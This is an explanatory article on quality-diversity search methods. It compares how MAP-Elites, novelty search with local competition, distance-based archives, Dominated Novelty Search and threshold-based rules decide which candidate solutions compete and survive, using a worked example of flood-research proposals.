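# Local and global quality competition in quality-diversity archives

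## What is a quality-diversity archive, and what does it mean to compete in one?

Quality-diversity algorithms are search methods that return a collection of solutions, called an archive, instead of a single best one. The solutions differ from one another in ways the user chooses beforehand, and each is as good as the search could make it for its kind. The methods come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science whose algorithms are modeled on natural selection. Many of their early uses were in robotics, where an engineer may want a six-legged robot that can walk in every direction and at many speeds, so a single fastest gait is of limited use. Every quality-diversity algorithm needs a rule for which solutions enter the archive and which are discarded, and these rules vary widely.

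### Searching with one score

An evolutionary search repeats a short loop. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the search holds a population of N candidates. In each round, it makes B new candidates by altering existing ones or combining two of them, gives each candidate a score, called its "fitness", and keeps the N highest-scoring of all N + B. A candidate can be anything the search can propose and score, such as a robot design, a program or a research proposal.

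Suppose, as a running example, that a search generates research proposals on river flooding, and a judge, human or machine, marks each one out of ten. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) uses a similar scale for both AI judges and human evaluators, where an overall mark of 7 or 8 means a solid idea worth pursuing. *SciDER* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents for automating research, which runs an evolutionary loop on ideas. A language model ranks the current pool for novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity, the system merges the four rankings into one weighted composite, and the top k ideas survive. This is global competition, because every idea competes with every other on the same scale, whatever kind of idea it is.

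Selection like this tends to leave only one kind of candidate. Suppose the flooding pool has ten places, and one proposal, a computer simulation, scores 8 while the rest score 6 or 7. Most small variations on the simulation will also score about 8. Each of these replaces the weakest remaining proposal, and after a few rounds the pool holds ten simulations.

The same thing happens even when two kinds are equally good. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews a proof that uses a toy problem called TwoMax. Candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, and the score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the all-ones and all-zeros strings tie for best. The algorithm picks a parent at random, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the worst member of the population with the child if the child scores at least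 as high. For populations that are small relative to n, the chance of finding both winners within n^(n−1) steps shrinks towards zero as n grows. Once the search has found one winner, say all zeros, it can produce another copy by flipping no bits, and copies fill the population before any candidate reaches all ones. After that, the search can reach all ones only through a mutation that flips every bit at once. With 30 bits, the odds of such a mutation are about one in 2 × 10^44.

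Sudholt calls this collapse premature convergence. Banning exact duplicates does not prevent it in TwoMax, because near-copies of the first winner take over instead. Convergence may be harmless if the user wants one good answer, but it is a problem if the user wants alternatives or the search has settled on the wrong answer.

### Deception, and searching for difference alone

A search settles on the wrong solution when its score leads away from the best one. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this "deception". Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get out, you first push your fingers further in, which seems to take you further from escaping. They call such intermediate positions stepping stones. A score that measures only closeness to the goal does not reward them.

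In their main experiment, evolution adjusted a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit, measured in a straight line. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored well and had to score worse before it could improve. On the harder of two mazes, selection by this score solved the task in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection solved it in 4.

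Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's alternative, ignores the score during the search and rewards a candidate for being unlike what has come before. It needs a description of what each candidate is like, apart from how good it is. This description is the descriptor, and in the maze it was simply the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ among the current population and a store of earlier novel candidates:

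ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

With k = 3, a flooding proposal whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a novelty of 0.3, while one that works from historical records and has neighbours at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 has a novelty of 0.8. The judge's marks do not affect this value. (On the judging scales of *Agentic-Ideation* and *SciDER*, by contrast, "novelty" is a judge's opinion and forms part of the score.) A candidate whose novelty exceeds a set minimum goes into the permanent store, which makes the search less likely to return to similar candidates.

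Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, far more than selection by score did, but the set-up helped. Much depends on the choice of descriptor, and final position suits a maze because a search that keeps finding new places will eventually find the exit if the number of places is limited. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls and let robots wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and selection by score in 2 of 100, a difference that was not significant.

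Novelty search also doesn't measure how good a candidate is. It rewards a robot for falling over in a new way, and would reward a flooding proposal for being incoherent in a new way.

### The best of every kind

Quality diversity brings back the score while still seeking different solutions. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) states the aim as a maximally diverse collection in which each member performs as well as possible. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), the descriptor typically captures how a solution solves the problem, while the score captures how well it does so.

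For the flooding proposals, the descriptor could be topic and method. Proposals to forecast floods by simulation and from historical records would sit in different parts of descriptor space, even if both score 6. A niche is a region of that space whose members count as the same kind. Many algorithms divide the space into a grid, where each cell is a niche with fixed borders. The highest-scoring candidate found so far in a niche is its elite. In the standard form that *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives, the archive holds at most one elite per cell, and a newcomer replaces an existing elite only if it scores strictly higher. Other archives use distances between candidates instead of a grid.

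Quality diversity assumes that every part of descriptor space is equally important, as Pugh and colleagues make explicit. This assumption distinguishes it from multimodal optimization, an older family of methods that also returns several answers but searches for local optima, which are candidates that no small change would improve. Suppose the judge's marks rise steadily as a flooding proposal relies less on historical records and more on simulation. The only peak is then at the simulation end. Multimodal optimization would not aim to return a records proposal, because any such proposal could gain marks by relying slightly more on simulation. A quality-diversity algorithm returns the best records proposal it can find, even though a slightly different proposal would score higher. Pugh and colleagues suggest the name "diverse quality" for approaches that seek a handful of the best local optima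 and so put quality first.

Equal importance is a decision about what the user wants, so no experiment could show it to be correct. A funder with a single grant to give might reasonably reject it. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) gives practical reasons for it in robotics. A robot needs slow gaits to manoeuvre, but a search for speed alone may not find any. A design that works in simulation may also fail on the physical robot, so it helps to have a different kind of design as a backup.

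They have a further reason that applies even to a user who cares about only one niche. Solutions of one kind can be stepping stones to solutions of another. A candidate's descriptor is unknown until the candidate is evaluated, so changing a simulation proposal to improve it may produce a passable records proposal, which a search confined to simulations would throw away. Cully and Demiris cite earlier experiments with walking robots in which building the whole collection together was at least five times faster than optimizing each behaviour on its own, and about ten times more accurate. But gaits for neighbouring directions are similar, and how far the benefit carries over to kinds that have little in common is an open question.

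### Measuring an archive

Two numbers recur in this literature. Coverage is the fraction of niches that hold at least one candidate. The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, adds up the best score in each niche and counts an empty niche as zero:

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where Qᵢ is the best score found in niche i and t is the number of niches. Suppose the flooding search has three niches. One search keeps the best proposal in each niche. Another keeps whatever scores highest overall and ends up with simulations only, though its best simulation is better than the first search's.

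| | Simulation | Laboratory model | Historical records | Coverage | QD-score | Mean of filled niches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each niche kept | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3/3 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Highest scores overall kept | 9 | empty | empty | 1/3 | 9 | 9.0 |

The broad archive has a much higher QD-score, but the narrow one has a higher mean quality across its filled niches, a measure that *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) calls precision. Precision times coverage is the average quality over all niches, counting empty ones as zero, which is 6.3 for the broad archive and 3 for the narrow one.

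The invented figures follow a pattern seen in practice. *Optimisation and Illumination of a Real-world Workforce Scheduling and Routing Application* (2018) compared an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm that keeps one elite per cell. MAP-Elites commonly covered over 70% of the cells. The ordinary algorithm converged on a single solution and covered very few cells, but it reached the highest precision because it used all its evaluations on those cells.

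The QD-score can reward filling an empty niche with a poor solution more than improving the best one. In the example above, raising the best simulation from 8 to 9 adds one point, while putting a proposal that scores 2 into an empty niche adds two. When someone uses the QD-score to compare rules of competition, a rule that protects weak niches therefore has an advantage, and a user who cares mainly about the top of the range also needs the best single score. The QD-score also makes sense only if scores cannot fall below zero, since otherwise filling a niche could lower the total. Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that some cells may be impossible to fill (physics may not allow a robot of a certain height and weight), so coverage below 100% need not mean that the search failed.

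### Where competition happens

Candidates compete at more than one point, and each point can have its own rule. Cully and Demiris split a quality-diversity algorithm into a container, which determines which candidates enter and leave the collection, and a selection operator, which determines which become parents. They treat the two as separate parts that a designer can recombine.

The broad archive in the table has elites with scores of 8, 6 and 5. If the search picks parents uniformly at random, as the original MAP-Elites does, the records proposal gets a third of the attempts at improvement. If it picks them in proportion to their scores, the records proposal gets 5/19, or about 26%, and the simulation gets 42%. If it develops only the top scorer, the records proposal stays in the archive but is never developed. The search can also pick parents by novelty, or by what Cully and Demiris call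 curiosity, a running tally that rises when a candidate's offspring enter the archive and falls when they do not.

Some current systems use one rule to admit solutions to the archive and another to choose the examples that guide new ones. OpenEvolve, as *GAE* (2026) describes it, stores programs in a grid and uses a language model to rewrite them. It samples a parent from the archive and shows the model that parent's code along with a set of top-ranked elites. The child enters the archive only if it beats the occupant of its own cell.

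Final selection happens after the search ends. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues imagine a user who looks through the archive and chooses a solution using knowledge that the score doesn't reflect, such as aesthetics or ease of manufacture. But a user may instead take the highest-scoring entry, which eliminates the solutions in every other niche regardless of any protection they had during the search.

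The same proposal with the same mark can be kept or discarded, depending on what it has to beat. Suppose the judge gives a new records proposal in the flooding search a mark of 5.5. That is higher than the 5 held by the current proposal in its niche, but lower than every other mark in the archive. If it has to beat only the other records proposal, it enters the archive and the search can build on it. If the archive has a minimum mark of 6, or room for only the two highest scorers, it is discarded immediately.

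## How do MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition keep quality contests local?

Some kinds of candidate can reach higher scores than others on any shared measure. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, illustrate this with a cheetah and an ant. Both move in interesting ways, but the cheetah's body lets it travel far faster, so even the best possible ant would lose a race to a mediocre cheetah.

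In Lehman and Stanley's paper, the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures evolve together. Earlier systems like this usually ended each run with a single body plan, which Lehman and Stanley blamed on global competition. If a medium-sized creature travels faster than a tall, light one, the medium body takes most of the places in the population and produces most of the offspring. The search then makes few attempts to improve the tall body, which is partly why its score stays low, and nobody learns how well it could have done.

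A user who only needs speed has no reason to object to a single winning body. Lehman and Stanley reply that which body wins may depend on the test, since one physics simulator might favour four legs and another a worm-like crawl. They also draw a parallel with nature, where bears do not suffer from the success of bacteria, but concede that it is inexact because a small parasite can make a much larger animal ill.

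### Replacing the score with a count of beaten neighbours

An obvious remedy is to keep the shared score and also reward novelty. The search then ranks candidates on both measures, usually by Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so neither dominates if each is better on a different measure. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the non-dominated front, which runs from the highest scorers to the most novel.

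Lehman and Stanley tested this combination but thought it wrong for their purpose, because the score in it is still global. Suppose the flooding search has produced these two proposals, and it looks at three neighbours of each:

| Proposal | Judge's mark | Novelty | Marks of its 3 nearest neighbours | Neighbours it outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8 | 0.3 | 9, 7, 7 | 2 |
| Historical records | 6 | 0.3 | 5, 5, 4 | 3 |

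When the two are compared on mark and novelty, the simulation dominates because they tie on novelty and it has the higher mark. *Quality Diversity* makes the general point that a global quality measure pushes a search towards the region with the highest scores, whether the search adds quality and novelty together or treats them as separate objectives.

Lehman and Stanley replaced the judge's mark with the number of neighbours a proposal beats, shown in the last column. The records proposal beats all three of its neighbours and the simulation beats only two, so the records proposal now dominates, although the judge's marks haven't changed.

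The full algorithm is called novelty search with local competition. In the experiment, a population of 1,000 creatures evolved for 500 generations, and each generation went through these steps:

1. The search breeds new creatures and simulates them. The distance a creature travels is its score. Its height, mass and number of active joints make up its descriptor.
2. For each creature, the search finds the 15 nearest neighbours in descriptor space.
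3. It averages the distances to those neighbours (squared distances, in this experiment) to get the creature's novelty.
4. It counts how many of the 15 have a lower score. This count, from 0 to 15, is the local competition score.
5. It ranks the creatures by Pareto dominance on novelty and local competition score. To choose a parent, it draws two creatures at random and takes the higher-ranked one.

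The experiment also used a third objective, which favoured genomes with an uncommon number of parts. Adding a body part often spoils a creature's movement at first, and this objective gave the altered creatures time to recover.

Accounts differ on where the neighbours come from. Lehman and Stanley define novelty against both the current population and a store of past candidates, but when describing the experiment they mention only creatures in the current population. *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (2022) allows neighbours from either source. It also scores a candidate by the share of neighbours it beats instead of the number, which doesn't change how candidates rank.

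The local competition score counts how many of a creature's 15 neighbours it outperforms, regardless of the margin. A creature that travels a centimetre further than each of its neighbours scores 15, the same as one that travels ten times as far as each of them. This is how the algorithm deals with unequal niches, since an ant that beats all its neighbours gets the same score as a cheetah that beats all of its own.

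### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites uses a grid instead of neighbours. The user picks a score, such as a robot's speed, and the dimensions of the descriptor, such as height, weight and energy used per metre. The user also decides how finely to cut each dimension. Ten intervals on each of three dimensions make 1,000 cells. Mouret and Clune then give the following procedure:

1. Generate a number of random candidates, evaluate them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several match one cell, keep the highest-scoring.
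2. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy at random, or combine it with another elite.
4. Evaluate the new candidate to get its score and descriptor.
5. Look up the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the candidate there. If the cell is occupied, store the candidate only if it scores higher than the occupant, and discard the occupant.
6. Return to step 2 until time or computing budget runs out.

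In step 5, an empty cell accepts any candidate, so a records proposal marked 1 gets in if the search has not yet found another records proposal. An occupied cell accepts only a better candidate, so a simulation marked 7.9 cannot replace one marked 8. The score in a filled cell therefore never falls, and it rises only when the search finds a better candidate for that cell. Nothing that happens in one cell can remove the elite in another.

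Cell size determines how local the contest is. A grid with a single cell would be an ordinary search for the highest score. If the cells are tiny, candidates rarely compete, and the archive fills with whatever the search found first. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and subdivides them during the search. Cully and Demiris point out another drawback of a fine grid. MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly, so each elite's share of the attempts at improvement shrinks as the archive fills.

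### How local is the neighbour count?

Mouret and Clune cite novelty search with local competition as an inspiration for MAP-Elites, but argue that contests in the earlier method are only partly local. It counts how many neighbours each candidate outscores, then ranks those counts across the whole population. A records proposal that beats 12 of its 15 neighbours must therefore compete for a place with simulations that beat 13 of theirs. The effort spent on one niche still depends on what happens in the others.

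Mouret and Clune describe the disadvantage by the size of the gap between a candidate and its neighbours. The 2011 algorithm scores local competition only by the number of neighbours a candidate beats, so a large gap elsewhere does no harm by itself. However, their objection still applies to these counts.

Their other objection is that the neighbours may not be similar. Once the population reaches 16, every candidate has 15 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. In a population of exactly 16, each candidate's neighbours are all the others, so the "local" count is its place in a global ranking. Rare kinds can face the same problem in a large population. If only five of 1,000 proposals are records proposals, each has at most four neighbours of its own kind and at least eleven of other kinds. On a grid with a separate cell for records, a records proposal would compete only with other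 records proposals.

The novelty objective makes up for much of this. Suppose a lone records proposal is marked 5 and its three nearest neighbours are simulations marked 7, 8 and 8. Its local competition score is 0, but if it is the most novel candidate in the population, nothing can dominate it. As more records proposals appear, its novelty falls, but more of its neighbours are also records proposals, so the local competition score becomes a fairer comparison. Because the same 15 neighbours determine both measures, its protection shifts gradually from novelty to local competition.

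Novelty search explores less steadily than MAP-Elites. It favours empty regions, but a region becomes less novel as it fills, so the population may drift away and later return. Mouret and Clune call this cycling, and say that a store of past candidates limits it but doesn't eliminate it. MAP-Elites avoids cycling because its archive is its population, and it chooses parents evenly from all filled cells. It also needs less computation. In novelty search, the time needed to find every candidate's neighbours grows slightly faster than the number of candidates, while MAP-Elites can look up a cell in the same time however large the archive is.

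A grid's borders are arbitrary, so two almost identical candidates never compete if they fall on either side of one, while two rather different candidates at opposite ends of a cell do. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues add that the user must know the range of each dimension in advance, and that cells no candidate can reach waste space in the archive. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. In one of their maze tasks, the descriptor is a robot's position at 30 moments, which gives 60 dimensions, and cutting each dimension in half would already make about 10^18 cells. To avoid this growth, Cully and Demiris mention dividing the space into a chosen number of regions, regardless of how many dimensions it has.

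### Archives without a grid

An unstructured archive stores candidates with their descriptors instead of dividing them into cells, and the distances between descriptors determine which candidates compete. Novelty search keeps its past candidates in this kind of archive. But Cully and Demiris explain that in the original version of novelty search with local competition, the archive kept the first candidate of each type and never replaced it with a better one. Quality affected only the population, which the user received at the end.

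A later algorithm, BR-Evolution, returned the archive as its result. A newcomer entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold, or if it outscored its nearest neighbour, which it then replaced. Cully and Demiris report that the novelty rule let in near-duplicates, because novelty is the average distance to several neighbours. A candidate at distances of 0.01, 0.9 and 1.0 from its neighbours has a novelty of 0.64, even though it is almost a copy of the nearest one.

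The archive also shrank at the edges. This can happen when high scores are easier to reach in the middle of descriptor space, as they can be for walking robots, where a slow gait is easier to find than a fast or sharply turning one. A candidate at the edge loses to a slightly better one a little nearer the middle, which may later lose to another nearer still. Each contest is between close neighbours, but together they reduce the archive's range, so local competition alone does not guarantee that diversity survives.

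Cully and Demiris proposed a stricter rule with a minimum distance, l, between members:

- If the newcomer's nearest neighbour is further away than l, the newcomer enters at any score.
- If the nearest neighbour is within l but the second nearest is not, the newcomer competes with the nearest and can replace it.
- If both are within l, the newcomer cannot enter, even if it scores higher than both.

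The contest in the middle case takes account of novelty as well as score. Requiring the newcomer to be better on both would keep out nearly everything, so Cully and Demiris allow it to be worse on one measure if it gains more on the other. Let N be novelty, Q the score, x₁ the newcomer and x₂ the current member. The newcomer wins if all three conditions hold:

N(x₁) ≥ (1 − ε) · N(x₂)

Q(x₁) ≥ (1 − ε) · Q(x₂)

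(N(x₁) − N(x₂)) · Q(x₂) > −(Q(x₁) − Q(x₂)) · N(x₂)

When novelty and quality are positive, the third condition means that the percentage gain on one measure must exceed the percentage loss on the other. The first two conditions cap the loss at a fraction ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the current member has a quality of 6 and a novelty of 0.50. A newcomer with 6.6 and 0.46 gains 10% in quality and loses 8% in novelty, so it gets in. One with 6.3 and 0.46 gains only 5% in quality for the same loss, so it stays out. One with 9 and 0.40 also stays out, because it loses 20% in novelty. The rule protects the edges of the archive, but it sometimes rejects a candidate of much higher quality.

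An archive like this needs only a measure of distance, so it suits candidates such as texts, which have no obvious grid. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a system for generating recommendations, each of which pairs an item with a written hypothesis. The system converts each new pair into a list of numbers that reflects its content, uses these numbers to find the nearest entries in the archive, and asks a language model whether the pair is novel compared with them. If the model judges it novel, the pair enters without any comparison of quality. Otherwise, it is compared blind with its single nearest neighbour, and the winner stays. These rules are much like those of MAP-Elites, except that the language model decides each time whether a niche is already taken.

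If the rule uses a fixed distance l, the user has to choose it, and a good value for one task can be useless for another. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried nine values of l on maze tasks with different descriptors, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 3. Even within one task, a single value may be too large for some regions of descriptor space and too small for others. Some systems adjust l during the search to keep the archive near a target size.

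### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues noticed that grids and distance-based archives can both be rewritten as an ordinary evolutionary search with one extra step. Before choosing which candidates to keep, the search replaces each one's score with a competition fitness, which depends on the other candidates' scores and descriptors. It then keeps the N candidates with the highest competition fitness.

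In MAP-Elites, the best candidate in each cell keeps its original score and every other candidate in that cell gets minus infinity. If there are N cells and N places, no cell's best candidate is ever cut, because there are at most N of them. The final ranking includes every candidate, but only the contests within cells affect the result. In an archive with a minimum distance, the loser of each contest between close neighbours similarly gets minus infinity.

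Once local competition takes this form, a designer can try other formulas. The one that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose is Dominated Novelty Search. For each candidate i:

1. Find every candidate with a higher score than i.
2. Measure the distance in descriptor space from i to each of them.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest. If fewer than k candidates have a higher score, average over those that do.

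f̃ᵢ = (1/k) · [d(i, 1) + d(i, 2) + … + d(i, k)]

Here f̃ᵢ is the competition fitness, and d(i, 1) to d(i, k) are the distances to the k nearest higher-scoring candidates. The top scorer has no such candidates, so its competition fitness is plus infinity and it always survives. Every other candidate can raise its competition fitness by scoring higher, which removes candidates from the calculation, or by differing more from those that outscore it.

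Suppose four flooding proposals lie along a line that runs from pure simulation at 0 to pure historical records at about 1, and k is 2:

| Proposal | Position | Mark | Distances to the nearest higher-scoring proposals | Competition fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 0.0 | 8 | none | +∞ |
| Simulation B | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory model | 0.5 | 6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Historical records | 0.9 | 5 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.60 |

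If the archive has three places, simulation B drops out despite having the second-highest mark, because a proposal of almost the same kind has a higher one. The records proposal has no better proposal near it.

Plain novelty counts every neighbour against a candidate, so a good candidate's novelty falls when the search produces poor imitations of it. Dominated Novelty Search ignores these imitations because they score lower than the candidate.

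Ties need care, especially when the judge gives whole marks. If ten copies of one simulation share the top mark, none has a higher-scoring rival, so all ten get plus infinity. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) avoid this by also counting rivals with equal scores. But two identical proposals that share the top mark would then each have a rival at distance zero, and both would come last.

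The method also extends to candidates with several quality scores. *Graph-Based Design of Soft Grippers with Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2026) measures a candidate's distance to the nearest candidates that Pareto-dominate it. If a judge scored flooding proposals separately for feasibility and impact, the only proposals that would count against a given one would be similar proposals that scored at least as high on both and higher on one.

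### Who can displace whom

Dominated Novelty Search needs no borders or minimum distance, but its competition is only partly local. It compares every candidate's score with every other's, and distance only determines how much losing a comparison counts. The final ranking also covers the whole pool and, unlike the one in the rewritten MAP-Elites, determines which candidates stay.

Suppose the archive now holds simulation A, the laboratory model and the records proposal. A proposal to interview residents arrives, with a mark of 4 and a position of 1.8, far from everything else. The two nearest proposals with higher marks are at distances of 0.9 and 1.3, so its competition fitness is the mean, 1.1. With simulation B gone, the records proposal has a fitness of 0.65 and the laboratory model 0.5. The archive has only three places, so the interview proposal replaces the laboratory model, even though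 it has a lower mark and uses a completely different method. This could not happen in MAP-Elites, because the interview proposal would occupy its own cell.

Calamita and colleagues describe removal under this rule as global and recurrent. Each update reranks the entire pool, so a new solution anywhere in descriptor space can push out an established member. In their tests, offspring of parents with short ancestries were more likely to enter the archive, but offspring of parents with long ancestries were more likely to remain 1,000 generations later.

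"Local" thus refers to different things in the four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Whose scores matter to a candidate | What can push a stored candidate out |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search with local competition | Its 15 nearest neighbours, at any distance | Candidates anywhere with a better Pareto rank |
| MAP-Elites | The occupant of its cell | A higher-scoring candidate in the same cell |
| Archive with minimum distance l | Its nearest neighbour, if closer than l | A newcomer closer than l with a better balance of score and novelty |
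| Dominated Novelty Search | The k nearest candidates that score higher, at any distance | Any arrival that moves it below the last place in the ranking |

The algorithms also differ in how they treat the best candidate overall. MAP-Elites replaces it only with something better, and Dominated Novelty Search gives it an infinite score. In an archive with a minimum distance, the best candidate can lose its place to a neighbour that is slightly worse but more novel. In novelty search with local competition, it can at most beat all 15 of its neighbours, so it is dominated by any lower-scoring candidate elsewhere that also beats all of its own neighbours and is more novel.

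## How does a single quality threshold work, and what lies between it and local competition?

Unlike the local contests of MAP-Elites, global rules apply the same standard to every candidate, whatever its kind. There are at least four such rules, and a candidate can pass one and fail another.

### Four global rules

Suppose the flooding search has found five proposals along a line from pure simulation at 0, through historical records near 1, to interviews with residents at 1.8. Each proposal's novelty is its average distance to its two nearest neighbours.

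| Proposal | Position | Mark | Novelty | Fixed minimum of 5.5 | At least 60% of best mark | Top three marks | Mark and novelty as two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 0.0 | 8 | 0.30 | in | in | in | in |
| Simulation B | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.25 | in | in | in | out |
| Laboratory model | 0.5 | 6 | 0.40 | in | in | in | in |
| Historical records | 0.9 | 5 | 0.60 | out | in | out | in |
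| Interviews | 1.8 | 4 | 1.10 | out | out | out | in |

A fixed minimum works like the pass mark in an exam. Both simulations and the laboratory model pass, and after that their marks make no difference, so the simulation marked 8 has no advantage over the laboratory model marked 6. Later arrivals cannot make any of them fail. If more candidates pass than the archive can hold, the search has to choose between them by another criterion, usually novelty or diversity.

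When the minimum is relative to the best score, candidates that pass are also treated as equal, but a candidate that passes now may fail later. In the table, 60% of the best mark is 4.8, so the records proposal passes with 5. If the search then finds a simulation marked 9, the minimum rises to 5.4 and the records proposal fails, although neither it nor any similar proposal has changed.

When an archive keeps the top N, candidates always compete on score, and the score needed to stay is that of the current Nth-best candidate rather than a fixed pass mark. The new simulation marked 9 would push the laboratory model out of the top three. Lists made this way also tend to be repetitive. *Analysis of Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation for Permutation Problems* (2021) notes that enumerating the k best solutions to a problem takes a lot of computation and often yields very similar solutions.

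The last column ranks candidates by Pareto dominance on raw score and novelty. Here too, no candidate passes permanently, and all keep competing on both measures. Simulation B drops out because simulation A has a higher mark and is more novel. The proposals marked 5 and 4 stay because they are unusual, and would stay even if the new simulation arrived between the two existing ones.

### Minimal criteria novelty search

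Evolutionary algorithms usually model natural selection as a contest for the highest fitness. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) argue that this model fails to capture how nature discovers complexity. Every successful organism has met the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and evolution keeps finding new ways to meet them.

Their algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, applies this idea directly. The user sets one or more criteria for the task, and only candidates that meet them can become parents. Those candidates then compete only on novelty, so exceeding the criteria gives no advantage.

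In his dissertation, Lehman (2012) presents this method and novelty search with local competition as separate extensions of novelty search, each based on a different view of evolution. The local version is based on the view that evolution is a drive towards diversity in which competition plays a "subservient role".

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) review earlier findings on the method in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*. On two maze tasks, it had found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by score. But choosing the criteria takes knowledge of the task, and a criterion that restricts the search too much can rule out whole types of solution. If the criteria are very strict, most changes to a passing candidate produce one that fails, which wastes evaluations.

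A single threshold works worst when no candidate passes it. Suppose the minimum mark is 7 and the first batch of flooding proposals scores between 2 and 5. No proposal qualifies as a parent, so the search doesn't favor a 5 over a 2, or an unusual proposal over a common one. Gomes and colleagues describe the search in this situation as effectively random. The usual remedy is to start from a candidate already evolved to meet the criteria, but then the search begins with only one kind of candidate.

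### A criterion that rises with the population

Gomes and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2012, called progressive minimal criteria novelty search. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, usually zero, so everything passes. In each generation g, the search finds the score v below which a fraction P of the population falls, and moves the threshold part of the way towards it:

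mc(g) = mc(g − 1) + max(0, (v(g) − mc(g − 1)) · S)

Here mc is the threshold and S controls how fast it moves. A candidate that scores at least mc(g) gets its novelty as its selection score, and any other candidate gets zero. The experiments used P = 0.50, which makes v the median score, and S = 0.25.

Suppose the median marks in four successive generations of flooding proposals are 4, 5, 6 and 2. The threshold starts at 0 and rises to 1, 2 and then 3 over the first three generations. The fourth median is below the threshold, so the formula leaves the threshold at 3.

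With these settings, a threshold that has just risen is always below the current median, so at least half the population passes. The search therefore cannot begin with everything failing, but it could reach that state later because the threshold never comes down. In the fourth generation above, at least half the proposals fail, and all of them would fail if the best scored 2.5.

The rule is also still global. If simulations improve and multiply until they make up most of the population, the median rises, and a records proposal has to reach the new threshold even if records proposals have not become any easier to improve. A fixed minimum does not have this effect, but the progressive version does not require anyone to know in advance which scores are achievable.

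### What a threshold is good for

Novelty search can spend all its time on candidates that differ in ways that don't matter for the task. Gomes and colleagues saw this in an experiment with simulated robots that shared one charging station. The robots had to take turns recharging to stay alive, and the score was highest if they all survived with plenty of energy.

In 10 of 30 runs, selection by score never produced controllers much better than the random ones it started with. In some of the low-scoring runs, one robot occupied the station while the others ran out of energy. In others, the robots hardly moved, which saved energy but made them less likely to find the station.

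Plain novelty search did well when the descriptor consisted of the number of surviving robots and their average energy. A larger descriptor also included how much the robots moved and how far they were from the station. Both added features are easy to vary without keeping any robots alive, and the search varied them. In almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived.

With the longer descriptor, the progressive threshold led to significantly higher scores than plain novelty search. Search with the threshold found the same broad range of behaviours but spent less effort on those where most robots died. With the shorter descriptor, the threshold made little difference to the best scores, presumably because there were fewer worthless behaviours to exclude.

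However, with the longer descriptor, a simple weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% score also beat plain novelty search. The experiment is good evidence for using quality in the search, but weaker evidence for using it as a threshold. Gomes and colleagues do say that the progressive threshold outperformed several other evolutionary algorithms in their earlier work.

Feasibility provides a different argument. *Constrained Novelty Search* points out that robot controllers must meet engineering constraints and computer game content must be playable. A game level with no route to the exit is unusable, however original it is, so comparing it only with other broken levels makes little sense. Search methods usually penalize such candidates by lowering their scores, but this doesn't carry over directly to novelty search, which doesn't select by score. The paper covers minimal criteria and proposes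 two-population methods, so that infeasible candidates need not compete directly with feasible ones.

A feasibility test and a minimum mark from a judge are both thresholds, but the case for a feasibility test is much stronger. A judge's mark might depend on what kind of level it is, whereas whether the level has a route to its exit does not.

A threshold can also save evaluations. Candidates that fail do not become parents, so the search never has to evaluate their offspring. If the test is quick, a failing candidate can also skip the slower part of its own evaluation. For example, a flooding proposal that relies on data nobody has collected need not go to a panel of experts. But a minimum on the experts' mark saves none of their time on the candidate itself, since they have to read the proposal before they can fail it. A high threshold can waste more evaluations than it saves, because many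 offspring miss it.

### Making the passing set as varied as possible

Evolutionary diversity optimisation builds a whole field on the fixed minimum. The user specifies the size of the collection, μ, and the lowest acceptable score, f_min. The search then looks for the most diverse set P that satisfies both:

maximise D(P) subject to |P| = μ and f(x) ≥ f_min for every x in P

Here f(x) is the score of candidate x, and D measures the diversity of the whole set. If lower scores are better, as with the length of a delivery route, the inequality is reversed.

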